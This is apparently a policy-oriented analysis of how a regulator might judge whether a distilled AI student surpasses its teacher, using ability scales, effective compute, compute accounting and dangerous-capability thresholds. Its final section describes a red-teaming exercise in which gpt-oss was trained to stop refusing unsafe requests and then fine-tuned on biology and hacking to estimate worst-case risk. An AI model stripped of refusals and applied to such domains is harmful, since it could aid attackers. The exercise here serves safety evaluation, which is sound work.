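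On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28 and GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 ± 46, where the ranges are 95% intervals. The 51-point gap multiplies the odds by about 1.34, so DeepSeek V4 Pro would have a 57% chance of solving a task that GPT-5.4 mini had a 50% chance of solving. The intervals overlap, but if the errors are independent, the probability that DeepSeek V4 Pro is really ahead is about 97%. The same arithmetic would apply to a student and its teacher, although these two models aren't such a pair.

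A regulator would have to be careful about filling in missing results. CAISI used a fitted statistical model to estimate DeepSeek's score on one set of hacking problems from its results on a subset of them. This is a sensible way to save money, but such estimates partly assume that the AI model follows the usual pattern, so they are a poor way to find out whether a distilled student departs from it.

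The scale also can't correct for a biased choice of benchmarks. On the tests DeepSeek selected, its model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On tests that CAISI chose before seeing the results, the model was closer to GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

CAISI, a government tester, favours one number for overall ability but fits a separate scale for hacking. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model matched GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall ability but Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking.

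### Real students on the index

Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low scores "despite being very capable within their domain". A possible example is the programming model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which scored 119.8 in an older version of the index, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B scored 128.4. Specialisation may not explain the whole gap, because the general-purpose model had extra training in following instructions and the two may have been tested on different benchmarks.

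The same version includes DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and a student that DeepSeek made by distilling R1 into Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Llama scored 127.5 before distillation, the student scored 136.4, and R1 scored 138.0. The student closed about 85% of the gap but did not surpass its teacher.

Phi-4 narrowly passed its teacher, GPT-4o, on Epoch's index, scoring 130.1 while three GPT-4o releases scored between 128.4 and 129.1. The lead is too small to mean much, since a later interval for GPT-4o's November 2024 release runs from 127.2 to 134.7. Yet phi-4 had scored below GPT-4o on 11 of the 13 benchmarks in its own developers' table, which shows how much the result depends on which benchmarks each model was tested on. Epoch's current list includes SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of the factual test on which phi-4 scored 3%, but the index doesn't lower a model's score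 for benchmarks it hasn't been tested on.

The order of two models can also change without either of them changing. GPT-5 mini was 1.6 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the older version of Epoch's index, and 1.6 points behind in the 2026 figures. Epoch had since started giving each model one number instead of one per setting, and it refits the whole index whenever new scores arrive. A rule that relied on the index would have to name a fixed version with fixed data. Otherwise, a student could become illegal because somebody tested a different model.

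#### Do distilled models fit the scale?

No published study appears to have made the obvious check, which is to compare distilled models' real scores with the ones their abilities predict. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps between real and predicted scores, but they grouped models by developer. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse.

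Epoch's older figures for a mock competition-maths exam allow a rough version of the check. R1's student scored 51%, while the six other entries within half a point of it on the index scored between 22% and 47%, with an average of 35%. So the student was much better at competition maths than its overall ability would suggest. But R1 also did better than the entries near it on the index, scoring 53% against their average of 45%. Both R1 and its student write out long reasoning, which most of the entries near them didn't do, and this could explain most of the difference.

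Phi-4 shows no such pattern. It scored 14% on the exam, and the six entries closest to it averaged 15%. Some of those neighbours may also be distilled models, so this check could miss an effect they share. Two students and one exam are too few to settle the question. A proper study would compare many distilled models with others of similar ability on every benchmark.

### How many abilities benchmarks measure

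A single number makes sense only if one ability explains most of the scores. Psychologists have long argued about whether this is true of people, who tend to do well on many kinds of mental test if they do well on one. They call the shared part of these scores the general factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) stresses that the term describes correlations between abilities, not how many abilities someone has.

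Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for a general factor in AI models' benchmark scores. The method finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the variation. The first component gave positive weight to every major benchmark and captured about half the variance. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at long tasks with tools but weak at vision and advanced maths, a profile common among Claude models. The remaining components looked like noise.

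The analysis offers two explanations for the general factor. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability drives all performance, so raising it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate and rise together only because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case.

If benchmark scores correlate because they reflect a shared underlying ability, training a student on a teacher's maths solutions should also improve its science and coding, and one number will describe the student well. But if they correlate because developers usually train models on all three subjects, a student trained only on maths will improve at maths without matching gains in the other two.

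Kearns (2025) proposes another explanation in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Kearns found that the dominant factor in a large set of benchmark results seemed to stand in for model size, since larger models do better on nearly everything. A statistical model of the scores that accounted for size separately removed that factor and predicted results on new benchmarks more accurately.

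Distillation weakens the link between size and ability because it gives a small student some of a large teacher's skills. The ECI doesn't use size, so being small doesn't directly lower a student's score. But if size is why scores on different benchmarks correlate, the correlation may be weaker for distilled students.

#### More than one dimension

Researchers disagree about how many distinct abilities models have. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one earlier study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another that found a single general factor.

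A four-ability version of Epoch's index separates abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks with tools, and older question-answering tests. But its table of scores is only 6% full, and repeated fits gave different sets of abilities until the builders added assumptions, including that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last. That assumption is reasonable for tracking progress but bad for testing whether a student has surpassed its teacher, because it could favour the newer model before its scores are considered.

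Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, had much fuller data. They gave the same 109,564 questions to 65 models and fitted a general ability along with several extra ones. For model $m$ and question $x$, the chance of a right answer is

$$p = \sigma\!\Big(\alpha_x\big(\Theta_{m,g} + \sum_k \Theta_{m,k} K_{x,k} - \delta_x\big)\Big)$$

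where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve, $\Theta_{m,g}$ is general ability, each $\Theta_{m,k}$ is an extra ability, and $K_{x,k}$ is how much the question depends on it. The researchers fitted this to 55 models at a time, then used a few answers from the other ten to predict their scores on 112 unseen tasks. After 16 well-chosen questions, the average error was below 7 percentage points, and after 128 it was below 6. A model with only one ability did worse.

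This is good evidence that the extra abilities are real, because they helped predict results left out of the fit. It doesn't show that such predictions could replace a full test of the student, since an error of 6 or 7 points is larger than the student's lead in any area of the worked pair. The predictions also rely on patterns among ordinary models (the main analysis left out reasoning models), and an unusual student could deviate from those patterns more than the average model does.

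A larger dataset may not solve the problem if many of its models are closely related. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard to separate real differences in ability from noise. But Krumdick and colleagues note that most of the models on that leaderboard are adaptations of a few base models. Thousands of closely related models provide less information about how abilities correlate than the same number of independent models would.

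### Whether distillation breaks the correlation

The best argument for a single scale is that benchmarks mostly rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Ho and colleagues also found that one number per model explained an average of 81% of the variance in scores on benchmarks with results for more than 40 models.

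These figures come from models that differ enormously in ability. Epoch cautions that benchmarks covering many years of releases tend to have higher correlations, because almost any test will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one. A student and its teacher are usually much closer in ability. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.73 because both reflect general ability, while each also depends on an unrelated skill. Among models whose general ability varies only a third as much, the correlation would fall to about 0.23. A scale that distinguishes generations of models very well could therefore be quite poor at ranking a student against its teacher.

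Experiments with narrow training data suggest that a model's abilities do not always improve together. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested several ways of teaching models the contents of particular documents, then measured their general ability on six benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B's average fell from 51.7% to between 38.1% and 44.4%. Qwen3's fell much less, from 69.1% to between 65.8% and 67.9%, so the damage depends heavily on the starting model. A student trained this way could become an expert on its documents and still score lower on a general ability scale.

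A model's abilities can also shift without changing its average score. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) distilled the skill of carrying out multi-step tasks into small models. One Qwen student's average on four general benchmarks went from 66.2% to 66.5%, but its score on a broad exam of academic subjects fell by 1.4 points and its score on school science questions rose by 2.2. These changes are small, and most people would reasonably say that the student's general ability had stayed the same.

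The evidence supports using a single scale for students trained on a wide range of the teacher's outputs, but gives good reason to distrust it for students trained on a narrow range. The tester can check which case applies by looking at the residuals, the differences between the student's actual scores and the scores predicted from its ability. In the earlier example, the student scored 17 points below its expected WeirdML score. If scores on that benchmark have a standard deviation of 5 points around their expected value, the shortfall is more than three standard deviations, and the regulator shouldn't trust the single number. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the shortfall is less than two standard deviations and could be chance.

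Fitting several abilities would describe an uneven student more accurately, but it would again give each model a list of numbers, and the regulator would still need a rule for deciding from them whether the student has surpassed its teacher.

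## Converting capability into effective compute

A 5-point lead on an ability scale has no meaning outside that scale. Effective compute expresses the lead in a more familiar unit, the training compute that a fixed reference recipe would need to reach the same performance. The recipe sets the architecture, data and training method, and the tester varies only the size of the run. If a student performs as well as a reference model trained with 10^24 FLOP, its effective compute is 10^24 FLOP, even if its developer used a thousandth of that.

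Effective compute can differ greatly from the computation a developer actually spends. OpenAI's GPT-4 took roughly 10,000 times as much computation to train as GPT-2. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that four years of better training methods multiplied the effect of that computation by about 80. Measured against GPT-2's training methods, GPT-4's effective compute was therefore about 800,000 times GPT-2's. The MIRI draft limits the computation spent on a model, whereas a test of whether a student has surpassed its teacher would compare their effective compute.

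### From loss to effective compute

The conversion relies on a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's performance to its training computation. Performance here usually means loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. A simple scaling law is

$$L = E + A\,C^{-a}$$

where $L$ is the loss and $C$ is the training computation. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, and $A$ and $a$ are positive constants that researchers fit to a series of reference models. Subtracting $E$ from both sides and solving for $C$ gives the effective compute of any model with loss $L$:

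$$C_{\text{eff}} = \left(\frac{A}{L - E}\right)^{1/a}$$

When a tester divides the student's effective compute by the teacher's, $A$ cancels out:

$$\frac{C_{\text{student}}}{C_{\text{teacher}}} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{teacher}} - E}{L_{\text{student}} - E}\right)^{1/a}$$

Suppose the teacher's loss is 2.00 and the student's is 1.97. The size of the student's lead depends heavily on the fitted constants.

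| $E$ | $a$ | Student's effective compute, as a multiple of the teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 0.15 | 2.0 |
| 1.7 | 0.05 | 8.2 |
| 1.8 | 0.15 | 3.0 |
| 1.9 | 0.15 | 10.8 |

The student leads in every row because a lower loss always means more effective compute. If the regulator uses only one measure of performance, the conversion can change how far ahead a model seems to be, but not which model is ahead. The size of the lead matters if the rule allows a margin or combines several tasks.

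Loss on ordinary text is a poor measure for many students, because a model trained to write out mathematical reasoning may get better at maths without getting better at predicting web pages. A tester can instead plot the reference models' benchmark scores against their training computation and find where the student's score falls on the curve. Each benchmark needs its own curve, and the method fails when the student scores higher than any reference model.

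### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) used this idea in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* to compare improvements made after a model's main training, such as better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. They measured a model's performance with the improvement, then estimated how much training computation the same kind of model would need to perform as well without it. The compute-equivalent gain is that estimate divided by the training computation the model actually had. A gain of 5 means the improvement helped as much as five times the training computation.

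One of their examples is Orca, a student with 13 billion parameters that learned from detailed explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The extra training used about 2.5% as much computation as training the starting model had, and Orca roughly matched ChatGPT across a range of tests. Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of about 10. OpenAI had not published how much computation it used to train GPT-3.5, so they took the middle of a range from 4 to 24.

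This gain compares a student with its own starting model, not with its teacher. If the starting model has an effective compute of $C_0$ and distillation gives a gain of $G$, the student surpasses its teacher only if

$$G \times C_0 > C_{\text{teacher}}$$

Orca's starting model took about 8 × 10^22 FLOP to train, and a common estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25, or 250 times as much. If the two training methods were equally efficient, a tenfold gain from distillation would leave Orca with 1/25 of GPT-4's effective compute. Distillation greatly improved Orca, which matched one of its teachers but remained far behind the other, GPT-4.

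A more controlled experiment gave much smaller gains. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained students with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, using a mixture of ordinary training and distillation. One teacher was the same size but had trained on 300 billion tokens. On text like the training data, its student did about as well as an ordinary model of that size would after 65 billion tokens, a gain of roughly 1.3. On text from other sources, the equivalent was about 80 billion tokens, a gain of 1.6. The teacher had trained on six times as much data as the student, so the student didn't surpass it on either measure.

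Very large gains can be a sign that the reference recipe is bad at the task, because if extra computation barely improves the reference model, even a small lead converts into an enormous multiple. Google made Minerva by training its language model PaLM further on scientific papers. On a hard maths benchmark, Minerva with 8 billion parameters beat ordinary PaLM with 540 billion, so the gain was at least 67 times. Davidson and colleagues fitted a line to PaLM's scores and estimated a gain of 1,700 times, or 1.2 million times when Minerva also took the most common of many answers. On easier school maths, their two estimates were 5 and 6 times. They consider some of the larger figures implausible.

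### Effective compute in company safety policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) used effective compute to help decide which models needed a comprehensive assessment. A model needed one if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have one, meaning that it had either reached four times the effective compute on automated tests in risky areas or accumulated six months of fine-tuning and other improvements. Anthropic counted those improvements in calendar time because it had no precise measure of their effect. This is a problem for a rule about distillation, which is often a form of fine-tuning.

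*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated that effective compute from pretraining (a model's initial training on bulk text) was growing more than tenfold a year, a rate at which it quadruples in about seven months. With post-training improvements included, the estimate was more than thirtyfold a year, which would reduce the quadrupling time to about five months.

The fourfold trigger no longer appears in the main text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. The company now promises to publish a risk analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, but it gives no numerical threshold. A footnote about the pace of progress still uses the idea of effective compute. If computation and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the "effective scaleup" is 9 times, and in a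 year at double the pace it would be about 81 times.

Anthropic had already had trouble with such multiples. An earlier version of the policy included a sixfold safety buffer, meant to ensure that tests gave enough warning before a model became dangerous. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says that its tests in one area were not designed to establish that buffer, and that it could not predict one with confidence using its techniques. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

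OpenAI also keeps its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, independent of "specific legal compute thresholds", according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI has since begun rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

### How an uneven student breaks the measure

A distilled student can have very different amounts of effective compute on different tasks. The table converts the example pair's scores into effective compute, using invented figures for how many points the reference recipe gains from ten times the compute.

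| Area | Student's lead, in points | Points gained from ten times the computation | Student's effective compute, as a multiple of the teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +6 | 8.6 | 5 |
| Science | +5 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Coding | −5 | 10 | 0.32 |
| Factual recall | −30 | 23 | 0.05 |
| Hacking | +5 | 10 | 3.2 |

The student has 5 times the teacher's effective compute in maths and 0.05 times in factual recall. The arithmetic mean of these two ratios is about 2.5, so the student seems to have surpassed its teacher. But the geometric mean, which is the square root of 5 × 0.05, is 0.5, so by that measure the student seems to be well behind.

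The arithmetic mean is a poor choice here because it implies that each model has surpassed the other. The student has 5 times the teacher's effective compute in maths and 0.05 times in recall, which average about 2.5. The teacher has 0.2 times the student's effective compute in maths and 20 times in recall, which average about 10. The geometric mean avoids this contradiction, giving 0.5 for the student relative to the teacher and 2 for the teacher relative to the student.

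The geometric mean still depends on how the tasks are weighted. If only maths and recall are included, the student leads when recall gets less than about 35% of the weight. With equal weight on all five areas, the geometric mean is 0.95, so the teacher is barely ahead. If ten times the computation added 26 points of recall instead of 23, the mean would be 1.02 and the student would be ahead, even with the same scores for both models.

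This happens because the geometric mean is in effect a weighted average of the point gaps. It divides each gap by the points that ten times the computation would add, so the areas where computation helps least count the most. An ability scale tends to do the opposite, giving more weight to benchmarks where scores rise steeply with ability. Neither set of weights reflects the purpose of the rule.

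Real gains from post-training are often this uneven. Davidson and colleagues examined Toolformer, a model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Its compute-equivalent gain was above 20 in factual knowledge and maths, but it had no significant gain in translation, even though one of its tools was a translator.

As distillation goes on, a student's effective compute can rise on the task it is learning while it falls elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) describes students made by cutting a teacher to half its size and then training it on one kind of task. When the students learned only the answers, they lost more general knowledge as the amount of task data grew. When they also learned from reasoning traces, they recovered some of it.

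The task also affects whether distilling reasoning is a good use of computation. Reasoning traces are 5 to 20 times as long as ordinary answers, so the developer could instead use the same computation to train a larger student on short answers. *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) compared these options using one teacher with its reasoning switched on or off. Training on reasoning traces was among the best uses of computation only on open-ended tasks, and only for students with at least 7 billion parameters.

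### Predicting a student's loss from its teacher's

A rule about surpassing would be easier to apply if developers could predict how good a student will be before training it. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, tried to make this possible. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, then fitted a formula for the student's loss:

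$$L_S = L_T + g \left(\frac{A'}{N_S^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

$L_S$ and $L_T$ are the student's and teacher's losses, $N_S$ is the number of parameters in the student, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens it learns from. The part in brackets shrinks as the student gets larger or sees more data. The factor $g$ measures how hard the teacher is to imitate:

$$g = \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1 + \left(\frac{L_T}{d_1 \tilde{L}_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}$$

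Here $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss the student would have reached through ordinary training, and the other letters are positive constants. As the teacher's loss falls, $g$ rises. A better teacher therefore gives the student a better target but is harder to copy. Past some point, improving the teacher makes the student worse, which researchers call the capacity gap.

In this formula, the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. Two teachers with the same loss should produce equally good students, even if one is large and briefly trained and the other is small and trained for longer.

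The formula can't predict that a student will surpass its teacher, because everything it adds to $L_T$ is positive. But some of the real students had lower losses than their teachers. Busbridge and colleagues report prediction errors of about 1% or less, which are small for planning a training run but too large for a close comparison. In the first row of the earlier table, reducing the teacher's loss by 1%, from 2.00 to 1.98, would raise its effective compute by almost 60%.

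These students also learned only from the teacher's probabilities. Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training matched or beat distillation when the student had enough data or compute. Distillation was more efficient when data or compute fell below a limit that depended on the student's size, and only if the teacher already existed or had other uses.

#### Later work

Lu and Liu's results support part of this formula. The table compares three teachers with almost the same perplexity, a measure of loss where lower is better. The gains are how much each teacher improved a student of the same size compared with ordinary training.

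| Teacher's parameters and training tokens | Teacher's perplexity | Gain on similar text | Gain on other text | Gain on 15 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, 300 billion tokens | 10.2 | 3.3% | 7.6% | 4.3% |
| 3.8 billion, 50 billion tokens | 10.3 | 3.0% | 6.1% | 3.4% |
| 8.0 billion, 30 billion tokens | 10.0 | 3.2% | 5.4% | 4.3% |

On text like the training data, the three teachers were about equally useful, as expected from the formula. On other text, the small teacher with the most training was clearly better than the large one with the least. On benchmarks, the teachers ranked in no clear order. A teacher's loss therefore seems to predict how well a student will learn the kind of text they both trained on, but not how well the student will do on other material.

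Lu and Liu also show that a student may surpass its teacher for reasons that have little to do with distillation. One teacher, with 0.7 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens of training, had a perplexity of 16.3. Its larger student easily surpassed it, reaching about 12.3. But the same student reached 12.2 through ordinary training alone, so distillation made it slightly worse on this measure.

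In maths, the teacher's size matters even when its score is known. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, paired five sizes of Qwen2.5 model as both teachers and students, giving 25 combinations. The teachers had reinforcement training on maths problems, and the students then learned from them through on-policy distillation. Bao and colleagues fitted the student's peak error rate as

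$$1 - G_{\text{peak}} = 0.97\, N_S^{-0.30}\, N_T^{0.27}\, (1 - G_T)^{0.95}$$

where $G_{\text{peak}}$ is the student's best score, $G_T$ is the teacher's score, and $N_S$ and $N_T$ are their sizes in billions of parameters. If the teacher is larger than the student, the formula replaces its size and score with those of a teacher the same size as the student.

Suppose two teachers both score 70%, but one has 1.5 billion parameters and the other has 7 billion. The formula predicts that a 14-billion-parameter student would reach about 84% with the small teacher and 76% with the large one. Perhaps a small model has to be unusually well trained to match a large one's score, and the student can benefit from both that training and its own greater size.

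Every student that was larger than its teacher had a higher peak score than the teacher. Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2023 that learning from a teacher couldn't improve the largest models, because the teacher has to be larger and better than the student. The newer results contradict that, at least for maths. But a student with 14 billion parameters may already have been better than a teacher with 0.5 billion before distillation began, which would make its lead less surprising.

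The formula also gives a developer some warning that a student will surpass its teacher. When Bao and colleagues left out the largest models and predicted those models' results from the rest, the typical error was less than one percentage point. This result comes from one family of models and one subject, with one run per combination. Kajitsuka and colleagues found that the effects of the capacity gap varied between reasoning tasks, so a formula fitted to maths may not work for other subjects.

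Bao and colleagues also tested chains of models, in which each student became the teacher of a larger one. Every chain peaked below a student of the same final size that learned directly from the smallest teacher, even though the chain's intermediate teachers scored higher than that teacher. This is evidence against the fear that small gains over a teacher will compound, but only for a loop that repeats the same distillation method on the same kind of problem.

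### Whose computation to count

Given how hard effective compute is to measure, a regulator might prefer to compare the computation developers actually spent. It would then have to decide how much of the teacher's computation belongs to the student. Epoch AI, in an article written with contributors from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, identifies three parts of the bill for distillation: training the student, training the teacher, and running the teacher to produce its outputs. Busbridge and colleagues write the total as

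$$\text{FLOP} \approx 6 N_S D_S + 2 N_T D_S\,\delta_1 + 6 N_T D_T\,\delta_2$$

if one operation through the network costs about two FLOP per parameter for each token. (They use a more exact cost for small models.) $N_T$ and $D_T$ are the teacher's parameters and training tokens. Setting $\delta_1$ to 1 includes the cost of running the teacher, and setting $\delta_2$ to 1 includes the cost of training it. Setting either to 0 leaves that cost out.

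Suppose a student with 8 billion parameters has trained on 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text. It then learns from 10 billion tokens of reasoning traces by a teacher with 200 billion parameters, which also trained on 15 trillion tokens. The developer kept only three of every ten traces the teacher wrote.

| Computation | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the student on the traces | 4.8 × 10^20 |
| Running the teacher, including for rejected traces | 1.3 × 10^22 |
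| The student's earlier training | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Training the teacher | 1.8 × 10^25 |

Running the teacher takes almost 30 times as much compute as training the student on its outputs, and training the teacher takes almost 40,000 times as much. The student's total could be anywhere from 4.8 × 10^20 to 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, depending on which of these the regulator includes.

None of these totals shows whether the student has surpassed its teacher, because the accounting rule determines which total is larger before anyone tests the models. If the regulator includes the teacher's training, every student has a larger total than its teacher, because the student's own compute is added to the teacher's. If the regulator leaves it out, almost every small student has a smaller total, however capable it is.

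The regulator could count a share of the teacher's training compute toward each student by setting $\delta_2$ between 0 and 1. If a teacher had 100 students, each student's total might include 1% of the teacher's compute. The developer could then reduce a student's total by training more students, without making that student any less capable. In self-distillation, the teacher and student also share the same earlier training, so a simple sum would count it twice.

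#### What existing rules and proposals count

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) makes the strictest proposal, which is to count all the computation a developer uses on a project, including training a teacher, preparing data and trying versions it later discards. Its example is DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of less than $6 million left out the teacher that had improved it. Developers would have to submit itemised accounts, and separate limits on money and computation would make it harder to stay under one by using more of the other.

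Casper and colleagues exempt models and data that other developers have released openly. Records for these are often incomplete, and anyone can use them for free. They suggest that this exemption not cover a developer's own recent releases, so that a company couldn't remove a half-finished model from the count by publishing it. They would also exempt work that only reduces risks to society.

These exemptions suit a rule about how much effort went into a model, but they would distort a test of whether a student has surpassed its teacher. Suppose two students train on identical traces from identical teachers, but one developer trained its teacher privately and the other downloaded an open copy. The students would be equally capable, but only the first student's compute total would include the teacher's training.

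The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends a narrower count, according to Casper and colleagues. It would include only end-to-end training, leave out repeated calculations and discarded branches of development, and let the method vary with the context. Casper and colleagues argue that this would allow developers to omit large parts of the work. For distillation, the narrower count would probably exclude the largest item in the table, the teacher's own training.

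The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, published in July 2025, count computation spent on generating synthetic data (data written by models) toward a model's training computation. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model usually takes on the legal duties of its provider if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training computation.

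The original model in that test is the one being modified, which in distillation is the student's starting model. In the example above, a third of its earlier training is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The distillation run and the traces together used about an eighteenth of that amount. Davidson and colleagues found that the fine-tuning they studied typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, so most students would fall far below the one-third threshold even if they had surpassed their teachers. The threshold assigns legal responsibility and was not designed to detect a better model.

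Counting synthetic data is also difficult in practice. A developer who buys answers from a closed model can't see how much computation the provider used, though Casper and colleagues would accept a reasonable estimate based on the price of computation. Synthetic data also now includes more than written answers. Epoch AI gives the example of Kimi K2, whose developers used models to create whole training environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Models can also filter or expand existing data, and it isn't obvious how much of that work a regulator should count toward the student's total.

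Generating synthetic data can take a lot of computation. Epoch AI estimates that generating phi-4's synthetic data took about a quarter of the model's pretraining budget, though it considers phi-4 an extreme case. Epoch AI's published estimates of training computation leave out synthetic data, so a regulator using them would have to add that computation to get a student's total.

### What spent computation can be used for

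Even a complete count of computation would be a poor guide to ability. Epoch AI's main criticism is that some uses of computation improve a model much more than others. Its example is OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which was probably built by training GPT-4o further with less than 10% of the computation used to pretrain it. On a set of graduate-level science questions, o1 scored 77%, up from GPT-4o's 48%. Epoch AI thinks that using the same amount of computation for more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

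Its second criticism is that existing counts leave out teachers, synthetic data and the reward models that grade a student's attempts during reinforcement training. Its third is that a finished model's abilities depend on the tools around it. Counting these additional sources of computation would address the second criticism but not the other two. Two students could use the same amount of computation even if one learned from correct answers and the other from wrong ones, so the count would not distinguish between them.

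The amount of compute actually spent is still useful for deciding which students to test, because inspectors can check it. Epoch AI suggests using it to find models that deserve scrutiny, not to predict exactly how capable they are. But a testing threshold based on the compute used in the student's own training run would miss many students of powerful teachers that were trained with little compute.

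A better trigger would depend on the models the student came from. For example, a regulator could require a surpassing test whenever either the teacher or the student's starting model was trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. This rule would cover the student in the table, even though its distillation run used only 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP. It would also cover every hobbyist who fine-tunes a small model on a few hundred answers from a large one, so the regulator would need to set a minimum size for the distillation run. But developers have made useful students with very little data, and any minimum would exempt some of them from testing.

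## Comparing only dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability test compares the student and teacher only on abilities that could enable severe harm, such as hacking. A regulator may not care whether the student is better at maths. In the worked pair, the student has surpassed its teacher at hacking, scoring 30% to the teacher's 25%, although its plain average is lower.

This approach avoids the argument over how much factual recall should count. It also gives developers a better incentive than a dominance rule does, because they can comply only by limiting the student's hacking ability, which is what the regulator wants.

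### Relative and absolute tests

A relative test compares the student with its teacher in a dangerous domain. An absolute test compares the student with a fixed danger line. If $s_d$ and $t_d$ are the student's and teacher's scores in domain $d$, and $\tau_d$ is the line, the student fails when

$$\text{relative: } s_d > t_d \qquad\qquad \text{absolute: } s_d \geq \tau_d$$

Suppose the regulator draws the line at solving 50% of the hacking problems.

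| Case | Teacher | Student | More dangerous than its teacher? | Past the danger line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked pair | 25 | 30 | Yes | No |
| A student that crosses the line | 45 | 55 | Yes | Yes |
| An exact copy of a dangerous teacher | 70 | 70 | No | Yes |
| A weaker copy of a dangerous teacher | 70 | 60 | No | Yes |

The absolute test limits dangerous models, however their developers made them. It doesn't use the teacher's score, so on its own it can't show that a student has surpassed its teacher. But it catches cheap copies of a dangerous teacher, which the relative test misses, and it works even when another company owns the teacher and won't let anyone test it.

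The weakness of the absolute test is that it allows steady growth below its threshold. In the example pair, the student solves a fifth more hacking problems than its teacher. If every later student improved on its teacher by the same proportion, the scores would be 25, 30, 36, 43 and 52, and the absolute test would flag only the fourth student. The relative test would flag the first student, but it would also flag a tiny model that solved 2% of the problems when its teacher solved 1%.

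The absolute test usually needs less data when the student's score is far from the danger line. With 40 hacking problems, the student's score of 30% has a standard error of about 7 points, so it is fairly clearly below the 50% line. If the two models' results differ on a fifth of the problems, the student's 5-point lead over its teacher also has a standard error of about 7 points, so the tester couldn't say whether the student is better at hacking than its teacher.

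### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI used both kinds of test in August 2025, before it released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In OpenAI's safety policy, "High" is the threshold for abilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". In biology, a model reaches it if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

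To find the worst case, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained a model as a well-funded attacker might. They assumed the attacker could spend millions of dollars on computation but could not build such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none. They then trained it to do biology with a web browser and to solve hacking puzzles in a terminal.

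The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge, and lower on the other three internal biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High". On outside tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's open model R1 with browsing.

The two tests therefore gave different results. Gpt-oss was slightly more capable in biology than the open models already available, but it was below the danger line. OpenAI considered the increase small and released the model. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models in the same way, so the comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's lead. The rivals were not gpt-oss's teachers, but a regulator could use the same method to compare a student with its teacher.

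The comparison with o3 was used to judge whether gpt-oss is below a fixed threshold for dangerous capability. If o3 is below the threshold and gpt-oss is no more capable than o3, then gpt-oss is below it too. But a student that surpasses a teacher below the threshold may still be below it itself.

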